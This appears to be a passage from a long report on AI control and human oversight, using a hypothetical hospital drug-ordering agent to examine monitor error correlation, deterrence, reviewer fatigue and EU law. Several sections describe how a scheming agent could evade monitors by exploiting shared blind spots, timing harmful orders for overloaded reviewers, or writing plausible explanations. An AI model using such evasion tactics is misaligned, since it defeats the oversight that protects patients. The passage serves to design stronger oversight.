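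Using a monitor from a different supplier only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

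A weaker model can therefore be a surprisingly good second monitor. The six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong on about 11% of the pairs, with a correlation of 0.44 between their errors. A group of small open models was wrong on 34%, but the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. On these averages, two leading models would both be wrong about 5.5% of the time, and a leading model and a small one about 4.8%. The small model would raise far more false alarms, and with time to read only 200 orders, the hospital might well be worse off using it. But the figures suggest that a weak trusted monitor can add something to a strong untrusted one. How much it would add for drug orders is unknown, and Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to different tasks or groups of models.

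### An agent that picks its moment

All these error rates are averages over cases a researcher chose, but an agent that means harm would choose its own. Suppose the hospital tests its monitor on 100 harmful orders. Ninety are for the wrong strength of a drug, and the monitor misses one of them. The other ten would slowly run down the stock of an emergency drug, and it misses nine. The overall miss rate is 10%, as in the screening calculation. But an agent that knew or guessed the monitor's weakness would write only orders of the second kind, and the monitor would miss nine out of ten. The pharmacists would then stop about 0.14 harmful orders in ten rather than 1.2.

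Two monitors might fail independently on ordinary mistakes and still share a blind spot, and one shared blind spot is enough for a capable agent to evade both. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) deals with a related case, in which developers train a model against a group of automated judges. The errors that matter in that case are the ones the judges share on outputs the trained model can reach. Comparing the judges will not expose an error that all of them endorse, because it produces no disagreement.

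The agent could also time a harmful order for when a public holiday has left reviewers with a long queue. One simulation, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), suggests that tired reviewers can catch less when more is flagged. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a fixed limit on each reviewer's load. Above that limit, the system must slow down or pause the less important agents, or the operator must bring in more reviewers.

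An average miss rate is appropriate only for unintentional errors. For the control claim, the hospital should therefore use the miss rate for the worst kind of order that a red team can find, at the worst time, with the monitors failing together.

### Deterrence

Human inspectors have always dealt with people who choose when to break the rules, and they rarely catch most of them. They rely on the prospect of being caught to deter violations. The theory of inspection grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental protection.

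Suppose cheating brings a gain g if it goes undetected and a loss L if an inspector finds it, and let p now stand for the probability that an inspector finds it. The expected result of cheating is (1 − p)g − pL, which is positive only if p is below g/(g + L). If g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. An inspector who would find only one violation in nine, or about 11%, can therefore deter someone who cheats only when the expected result is positive.

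Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives this condition for states that have signed a disarmament treaty, and a similar one for passengers on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between paying a fare f and risking a fine b when the chance of an inspection is f/b, or 5% for a 3-euro fare and a 60-euro fine. The real figures for Munich roughly fitted the formula, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

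A dishonest human buyer in the agent's place would face similar odds. The chance that the monitor flags a harmful order, that the order is among the 200 and that the pharmacist recognises it is about 12.5%, which is just enough to deter someone for whom L is nine times g. But a buyer who had learned to write orders the monitor never flags would face no risk. If the pharmacists also read 1% of unflagged orders at random, his risk would be 0.7%, and L would have to be more than 140 times g to deter him.

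If false alarms are harmful, an inspector who expects honest behaviour would rather not inspect, but once he stops, people have a reason to cheat again. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this cycle by announcing in advance how strictly he will inspect, provided that people believe him. The hospital could similarly write the rate of spot checks into the protocol, so that nobody can quietly reduce it after several uneventful months.

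None of this helps much with a model until someone can estimate L. A human buyer could lose his job, his freedom and his reputation. The hospital can restrict the agent, shut it down or have the developer retrain it, but whether the agent loses anything it cares about depends on what it wants. L could be enormous for a model with a long-term aim, because operators who catch one copy can withdraw the rest, and the model and all its copies might lose every later opportunity. A model that wants one particular harm, and does not care what happens afterwards, loses very little. If g = 9 and L = 1, the threshold rises to 90%, and if L = 0, no inspection rate below 100% is enough.

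Baum and colleagues go further and reject the assumption behind the formula. Economists assume that an agent has its own interests, which a principal can bring into line through incentives, but Baum and colleagues think this does not carry over to AI agents. Their view seems right for many ordinary failures but less convincing for scheming, since a model that hides its goal presumably takes some account of the risk of detection. Even then, an operator who does not know the goal cannot calculate L.

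The control claim has to hold for every motivation, so it has to cover a model with L = 0. Deterrence may be real and useful, like the rewards for cooperation discussed earlier, but the hospital cannot count on it in the claim and can credit auditing only with the harm it stops.

The pharmacists' checks can prevent more harm than the refused orders alone would have caused, because finding one harmful order lets the hospital suspend the agent at every site. If an agent sends ten harmful orders and each independently has a 12.5% chance of discovery, the chance that the pharmacists find at least one is about 74%. Suspension depends on a pharmacist recognising the order as a possible sign of bad intent and reporting it, instead of correcting it as a slip. Reporting and suspension also take time, so an agent that sent all ten orders on the same afternoon might finish before anyone reacted.

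### Stated controls and operating controls

The numbers in these calculations describe what people and software actually do, which may differ from what a hospital's policy documents describe. A legal commentary published by Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a control. The stated control is the sentence in the policy, such as "a pharmacist reviews every flagged order". The operating control is whatever makes this happen, including the reviewer's training, time and power to refuse. The third thing is the evidence that the control operated, in a given case or over a period.

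There is time to review only 200 of the 1,009 flagged orders, so the hospital's sentence is false even if no one does anything wrong. A software setting determines what happens to the other 809. If they wait for a pharmacist, some patients will go without medicines. If the software releases them after four hours, the hospital in effect has automatic approval with a delay. The managers may not know which setting is in force, and the policy's wording would be the same either way.

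Mondaq's commentary lists questions for finding such gaps. One is what information the reviewer gets. A pharmacist who sees the order and a suspicion score, but not the stock records, has the authority to refuse but no good basis for doing so. Another is when the review happens. A review after the supplier has dispatched the drugs may help the hospital correct a mistake, but it is too late to prevent it. The list also includes what happens after a refusal and whether anyone changes the system as a result.

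A log may record 200 approvals, each with a pharmacist's name, without showing whether she read what she approved. Auditors following PCAOB's *AS 2201* test whether a control would work if people carried it out as intended, and separately test whether people do carry it out that way and are competent to do so. Tests provide stronger evidence when they cover a longer period or take place closer to the assessment date. Under the standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

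The hospital's ordinary records would provide very little evidence of either kind, because the pharmacists see fewer than two harmful orders a month and may not notice them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the items under review and counting how many the reviewers catch under their normal load. The hospital could plant 50 harmful orders, with a safeguard that cancels any the pharmacists approve. If the pharmacists catch 35, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The estimate also applies only to orders like the planted ones. The red team should write these orders, because any that a member of staff makes up in a spare hour will probably be easier to spot than those a capable agent would write.

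## Whether human reviewers can do the job given to them

AI control and meaningful human control both depend on a person who notices that something is wrong and acts on it. In the hospital's control protocol, that person is the pharmacist who receives the flagged orders. Meaningful human control needs a person who satisfies the tracing condition. The screening calculation assumed that the pharmacists would recognise 70% of the harmful orders they read. Whether real pharmacists could do that depends on what they can see and do, and on the state they are in when an order arrives.

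### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive from it four conditions that an effective reviewer must meet. One can ask whether the hospital's pharmacists meet each condition.

| Condition | What it means | Question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | If a pharmacist refuses an order, does it stay refused? |
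| Epistemic access | The reviewer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible responses | Can she see the stock records and the ward's request, and does she know what the agent tends to get wrong? |
| Self-control | The reviewer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through | Is she still alert when she reaches the last order of a night shift? |
| Fitting intentions | The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests due weight | Does refusing an order cost her anything, such as a missed target? |

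A pharmacist who meets three of the conditions may still prevent nothing. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a reviewer influence. The hospital's refusal button would be a pseudo-option if the agent could resubmit the same order an hour later under a new number. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also distinguish whether a reviewer can intervene from whether intervening is feasible at the time, given the effort, delay and risk of being wrong. In the hospital, refusing an order is least feasible when the drug has nearly run out.

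Failures of self-control need not be the reviewer's fault. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. A reviewer's intentions also depend partly on the employer. For example, a pharmacist who must both limit spending and refuse unsafe orders has duties that can conflict. Making reviewers account for their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they must file a report each time they overrule the system, they may overrule it too rarely.

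Reviewers may also have AI do the review for them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded model answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. If a busy pharmacist asks a chatbot whether an order looks right, the hospital has a second automated monitor where it thinks it has a human reviewer.

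### Evidence on people who check machines

Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve its decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to do best where the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

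A reviewer can catch most of a system's mistakes and still lower its accuracy. If an agent gets 95 of 100 orders right, and a pharmacist corrects three of the five mistakes but wrongly changes six good orders, only 92 end up right. The review could still be worthwhile for the control claim, because one of the three corrected mistakes might have killed someone, while a wrongly changed order might cause only a short delay. The meta-analysis measured overall performance in experiments that mostly predate today's agents, so it does not show that people are useless at stopping rare and serious harm. But a hospital that expects its pharmacists to improve the agent's orders needs its own evidence that they do.

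One reason reviewers do badly is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with a system that usually works well, because reviewers then have good reason to focus elsewhere. People may also become careless after a long period without bad consequences. Seeing the machine's answer first also draws a reviewer's judgement towards it. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant will tend to notice the facts that fit the score. However, Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators identified a system's errors.

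Most of this research concerns systems that give one answer at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make the reviewer's job harder. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be misleading. The person supervising it is often the one who wants the task finished. She receives one permission request after another and eventually stops paying close attention to what she approves, a problem known in the field as approval fatigue.

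Studies of people who supervise agents support parts of this account. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, and then found even simple problems hard to locate and fix. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, concludes that a user's intervention is meaningful only if it comes before a small divergence grows into a serious failure. It also found that current approaches often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise.

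A hospital reviewer who read the agent's one-line reason for an order and skipped the stock records would be making the same mistake as one who trusted the plan. They would be checking only whether the explanation makes sense, and a capable agent can write a sensible explanation for a harmful order.

### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues' more unusual claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents, citing research that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of professional skill. Newcomers may be worse off than experts, because they may never acquire the skill.

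The hospital's protocol also relies on pharmacists to order drugs themselves in an emergency. After two years in which the agent has placed nearly every order, some pharmacists may no longer know which supplier can deliver overnight or how much of a drug a ward uses in a normal week. They would then be less likely to recognise a bad order and slower to replace it.

There is little evidence of how much ability people lose by supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this loss or how quickly it happens. Their position paper brings together research on older automation, chatbots and coding, along with developers' own reports. They cite what they call initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this is weak evidence about a pharmacist's ability to spot a wrong dose.

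They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference makes experience with search engines a poor guide, but it does not establish that people cannot adapt to agents. Until that is known, a hospital has to keep testing its pharmacists.

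Poor review can also affect the agent. Developers often train models on people's approval, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and training then rewards confident, easily skimmed summaries. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. This could happen without any model scheming, but it would make the agent better at persuading pharmacists, and the hospital's safety claim depends partly on that ability being limited. The hospital should therefore ask whether the developer trains models on the pharmacists' approvals.

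### Approval that controls nothing

If review fails in these ways, the hospital may be worse off than with no reviewers, because a pharmacist's name on an order suggests that someone has judged it. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises the possibility that oversight merely convinces people to trust AI. Baum and colleagues, drawing on empirical work by Faas and others, warn that a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that the person in charge has not substantively controlled.

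In a related experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible reviewers feel when a system narrows their choices. Each of 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system let participants select all six or only four, two or one, depending on their group. The system left the correct action available for the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant saw at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility.

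Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had less influence on the outcome and knew less about the situation. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. All participants could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting did nothing to save the drone.

The one-option group chose most accurately because the software left them only the right answer. Narrowing the choice to four or two options did not significantly improve accuracy over six. So in this experiment, the restriction improved safety only when it left the person nothing to decide, and Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required at all in such cases. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, so the result may not apply to professionals. The experiment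 also concerns how responsible people felt, and someone can feel responsible without having any control.

The hospital can still use the finding when it designs the pharmacists' screen. If the screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue", and returned orders go out later anyway, a pharmacist is in much the same position as the one-option group. Two real options, such as approving the order or replacing it from the pharmacy's reserve the same day, may be enough. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful way to narrow the choice, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a known probability, and a person decides only when the set contains more than one answer. For certain tasks, having people choose from such a set made the combined decisions more accurate. The guarantee assumes that the machine's errors are unintentional, so it would not hold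 against a scheming model that chose which answers to leave out.

### Redesigning the review

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers and employers design for the reviewer's attention and skill as seriously as for the agent's performance. Some of their measures make the reviewer think before she sees the agent's answer. For example, a pharmacist could check the stock records and enter the quantity she would order before seeing the agent's figure. Sterz and colleagues report that having people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, though people like such systems less. Thinking first also takes longer, so the hospital might reserve this step for potentially lethal drugs.

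Reviewers can also look at related actions together. A screen showing all of a month's orders for one drug could reveal that its stock is slowly being run down. Other proposals include giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the role. Many of these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement is already slipping, because they do not depend on her noticing.

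To find out whether review is getting worse, the employer can record how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent. These figures are ambiguous on their own. If pharmacists refused 20 of 200 orders in January and only 8 of 200 in June, the agent may have improved, or the pharmacists may be checking less carefully. Planting errors in some orders helps show which explanation is right. If the pharmacists still catch about 70% of the planted errors in June, the agent has probably improved, while a fall to 40% would suggest that the reviewers have got worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are workplace surveillance, and that people may aim for good figures instead of careful reviews. A pharmacist who knows that her manager times her reviews can leave an order open on the screen while she does something else.

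Reviewers need regular practice without the agent to keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares this to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that institutions should require such practice instead of leaving it to individuals. At 200 orders a day, the pharmacists could place every order themselves one day in twenty, an average of ten a day. That would reduce the saving from the agent by about 5% and show the managers whether the hospital could cope if it had to switch the agent off.

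Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them together. The available tests cover single features in short sessions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made decisions fairer, but explanations from a dishonest AI system could mislead a reviewer.

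The other limitation is time. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions in a session that lasted about 11 minutes. The experiment in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), about court cases in which one party has failed to respond, allowed ten minutes per case, while court staff typically take about four. Such experiments can compare designs, but they reveal little about a pharmacist's attention after six months of mostly harmless orders, which the hospital will have to measure itself.

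### What the law requires

Lawmakers began requiring human oversight well before there was good evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, and many of these gave people a right to request human review afterwards. An organisation can satisfy such a restriction by adding a person who has no effect on the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has since warned that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability.

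Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
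- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital's agent is high-risk, the developer would have to build in a working way for reviewers to refuse its actions, and the hospital would have to assign pharmacists with the knowledge and authority to use it.

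Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final version of the Act with their four conditions. They found that it covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control but includes little about intentions, because the law deals with what people do. They also noted that Article 14 mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input, which for the hospital's agent includes the stock records. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the Act more broadly for basing its idea of oversight on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and what reviewers can know.

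*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that checking an agent's actions afterwards is not enough when they are irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo them where possible, and limits that the user can adjust. The hospital could then review its bandage orders at the end of the week, but someone would have to confirm an order for concentrated potassium before it went out. Baum and colleagues think that even this kind of review has limits with agents, and that part of the oversight has to happen before the agent starts work.

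None of these duties binds the hospital yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for most high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). McClune complains that although the 2027 date is approaching, nobody has said exactly how companies should comply or who the human in the loop should be.

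The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. A pharmacist who writes down her own figure before seeing the agent's comes closer to that than one who starts from the agent's. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available.

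The committee recommended a risk-based AI bill and an independent oversight body. Its recommendations are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline for replying.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which also has no legal force. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026) reports their argument that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They call for strong rules, a pace of development that matches the danger, independent capacity to evaluate models, and a system for safety and continuous learning. They also want stronger testing and oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Part of the hospital's ordering fits that description,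 since it runs with little supervision and nobody can take back a drug a patient has received.

### Judging danger and judging purpose

The advisers also call for protecting human agency, and DG Humana asks whose agency they mean. It gives the hypothetical example of a housing office clerk who has forty minutes to check a ranking of two hundred applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She can move a name, but she cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot speak to her. More time would help her find mistakes in the ranking, but it would not by itself let her question whether the office is using the right criteria.

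The hospital's pharmacists could check the agent's orders only for danger, or they could also judge whether the ordering serves the right needs. To check for danger, a pharmacist compares each order with existing standards, such as the drug's usual strength and the ward's normal use. This check is enough for the control claim, and the hospital can test it with planted orders. But an agent that saves money by barely stocking a medicine that only a few patients take would pass every such check, because no single order is dangerous. To object, a pharmacist has to ask what the ordering is for and whose needs it should serve, and hear from the patients and their doctors.

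A reviewer's place in the process does not determine which of these jobs she does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human involvement that is part of making a decision from involvement that corrects how a system operates. A pharmacist who must sign every potassium order is part of each decision, but she may check only the dose. A colleague who reads the monthly shortage figures has no part in any single order, but she may notice that the shortages keep affecting the same few patients.

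Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to both jobs but require different things of each. Someone who judges purpose needs to know less about how the agent fails and more about the people it affects. She needs the power to change the agent's instructions, which the night-shift pharmacist probably lacks and perhaps should not have. Her intentions can also be compromised in a different way, because the managers who set the cost target may also decide whether she is promoted. The hospital should therefore assign this work to a named person, with time set aside, instead of assuming that whoever clears the queue of flagged orders will also do it.

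## How to test whether a system follows human reasons

Someone judging the purpose of the hospital's ordering can use the tracking condition, under which the ordering should change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. The hospital can test this by changing them one at a time in a copy of the system with invented patients and checking whether the ordering changes as it should. But it first has to decide which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are and how reliable the response must be, and philosophers disagree about all three.

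### Control over one's own actions

Fischer and Ravizza use guidance control to explain why people are responsible for some of their actions and not for others. They look at the process that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

The process has to be "moderately" responsive to reasons, which Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises as recognising the relevant reasons in many circumstances and leading the person to act on some of them in some circumstances. The standard for acting on reasons is lower than the standard for recognising them, so a person who knows better and gives in to temptation can still be responsible. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a process that falls short, an agoraphobic man sees that someone in the street needs help, which he could give without serious risk. He accepts that he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely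 difficult.

To find out whether a process responds to reasons, one has to ask what it would have done if the reasons had been different. A smoke alarm that is silent in a clean kitchen may be working or broken, depending on whether it would sound if there were smoke. It doesn't matter whether the person involved could have brought about the hypothetical situation, because it is used only to learn about the process that actually operated.

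The person must also have made the process her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see, based on her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew she was relying on chance. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons belong to whoever brainwashed her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based the tracking condition on responsiveness to reasons and the tracing condition on ownership of the process.

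### From one mind to a hospital

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an influential view in philosophy and cognitive science that the mind extends beyond the brain, and propose treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. The system then includes much more than the software. For a self-driving car, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) includes the vehicle's operators, the traffic around it, and the social, legal and political arrangements in which it drives. In the hospital, the system would include the agent, the monitor, the pharmacists, the supplier list, the budget and the complaints procedure.

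On this view, no single part of the system has to understand every reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes kept them out of its way. The hospital's agent does not need to understand why concentrated potassium is dangerous if a pharmacist who knows the danger reviews every potassium order before it goes through. Even a very perceptive agent would not be enough if the budget software cancelled every order above a certain price.

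The extension assumes that a process spread across many people and machines can count as the process by which people act. That is debatable, but the hospital can test whether its ordering responds to reasons without deciding whether the stock database is part of anyone's mind. The assumption matters more to someone arguing that a person is responsible for what the system did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also assume that a theory about one person applies to a group. Fischer and Ravizza did not have to ask whose reasons counted, since only one person was deciding. In a hospital, managers, doctors and patients may want different things, and most later disputes about the tracking condition start from the question of whose reasons count.

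### Following the facts and following the reasons

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to explain why a true and well-founded belief can fall short of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a television viewer who is watching Federer nearly beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While she makes coffee, rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, convinced that he has won. When play resumes, he does win. Her belief is true and well-founded, but it is not knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

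Nozick therefore adds two conditionals, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt to machines. Let P be a possible fact, such as the presence of children near a military target, and M the method or system that people use to find out about it:

- If P were false, M would not indicate that P is true.
- If P were true, M would indicate that P is true.

Both concern situations that may never have arisen. In the hospital example, P might be that a ward will run out of insulin by Friday. A forecast that always predicted enough insulin would be right every week without a shortage, but it would not track the stock, because it would predict the same thing if the insulin were about to run out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, so software that works with probabilities can meet the conditions, although someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

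They require the system to follow the relevant human reasons as well as the facts, and to put those reasons into effect. Suppose the patients on a ward come to care more about staying alert than about complete pain relief, and their doctors agree. The stock room hasn't changed, but the hospital should now order a different painkiller. A system that keeps ordering the old one from accurate stock records is following the facts but not the reasons. An agent with up-to-date instructions and a false stock figure has the opposite problem.

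### Good results from following the wrong thing

A system can perform well for a long time by following something that only tends to accompany what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an example from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not, so the program learned to look for snow.

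| | Snow in the background | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Answers "wolf" (right) | Answers "husky" (wrong) |
| Husky | Answers "wolf" (wrong) | Answers "husky" (right) |

The program's score depends on which pictures the testers choose. If 95 of every 100 show either a wolf in snow or a husky without snow, the program is right 95% of the time. If the testers use equal numbers of wolves and huskies, and show half of each in snow, it is right half the time, no better than chance. Adding more pictures of the usual two kinds would not expose the fault.

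The hospital's agent could make a similar mistake by following past use instead of need. Suppose a ward needs 30 doses of a drug each month, and the agent orders whatever the ward used the month before. This works until a supplier can deliver only 10. The ward uses all 10, so the agent orders 10 the next month and keeps ordering 10 after the supplier recovers. The records look excellent because the ward wastes no doses. To find the fault, a tester has to make need differ from past use, for example by simulating a shortage or adding new patients.

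A system can also fail by responding to things that should make no difference. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. A test should therefore include changes that ought to have no effect. If the agent orders less for a ward after testers change only the ward's name, it is responding to something it should ignore.

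### Single actions and longer plans

The reasons for an action can be proximal or distal. Veluwenkamp quotes an example from Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio in which a car steers right. The driver intends to leave the motorway, and she also wants to get home, go to bed early, and do well in her job. Each of these helps to explain the turn. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason because it is simple and close to the action. Her plans, and the values and norms behind them, are distal reasons.

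A system can follow proximal reasons well and still fail on distal ones. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way whenever it should, but does not follow the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. They expect the problem to be worse with agents, because an agent makes many small decisions, each of which may be easy to defend. Their example is a secretary agent that declines meeting requests over a week for good reasons, such as a full diary. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, although their supervisor considers mentoring one of her most important duties. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a reason to see it, and confidential work circulates far more widely than she would allow.

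The hospital would therefore learn little about distal reasons by checking single orders. Its testers have to run a month of ordering twice, changing one plan or value the second time, and compare the totals.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest a simple rule, which Kozlovski sets out, for resolving conflicts between reasons. The system rules out any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal reason that remains. In their story, a driver called Lucy takes the wheel, and the car lets her steer until she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car then takes over because her wish to steer conflicts with her more distal interest in safety.

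The rule works in Lucy's case, but a reason's distance is a poor guide to its importance. A hospital's annual savings plan is more distal than a nurse's urgent request for adrenaline, but nobody would want the plan to take priority. A defender of the rule can answer that protecting patients' lives is more distal still and overrides the plan. That gives the right result, but only because someone included protecting patients' lives in the list of reasons.

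### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Suppose the managers want the agent to buy a cheaper epilepsy drug because they believe it works equally well for every patient, but a few patients have seizures on it. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which on an influential account consist of a belief and a desire, from normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action whether or not anyone has noticed them. The managers have a motivating reason to buy the cheaper drug for all the patients, but the seizures are a normative reason not to.

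Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons in the tracking condition must be normative reasons. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so he responds to motivating reasons. But theories like Fischer and Ravizza's deny that he is in control, because he cannot act on the good reasons he has to stop. Meaningful human control gets part of its appeal from these theories, so it can hardly keep their support if it uses a different kind of reason.

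This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons, because the managers could be wrong about either tomorrow's order or a five-year plan.

The choice affects which systems pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They conclude that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the reasons of the person who deployed it. In their view, a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If only normative reasons count, the weapon presumably fails, since it doesn't respond to the strong reasons against the attack. The same would apply to an agent that carried out a decision to leave a few patients without their medicine to save money. Veluwenkamp's reading fits the hospital's question better, because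 the hospital wants to know whether its ordering responds to the reasons of the people it serves.

A system that follows only normative reasons can also seem intrusive. Kozlovski describes a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse, although it could sensibly refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. One could reply that a person's right to decide where he goes is itself a normative reason for the car to take him, but designers would still have to decide how far that right extends.

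Some philosophers reject the starting point and hold that people have reasons only where something motivates them. Veluwenkamp answers that many of them mean the motives a person would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be a mistake for a system to follow people's actual motives. Others accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be good. For them, his argument at least exposes an assumption behind meaningful human control.

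### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

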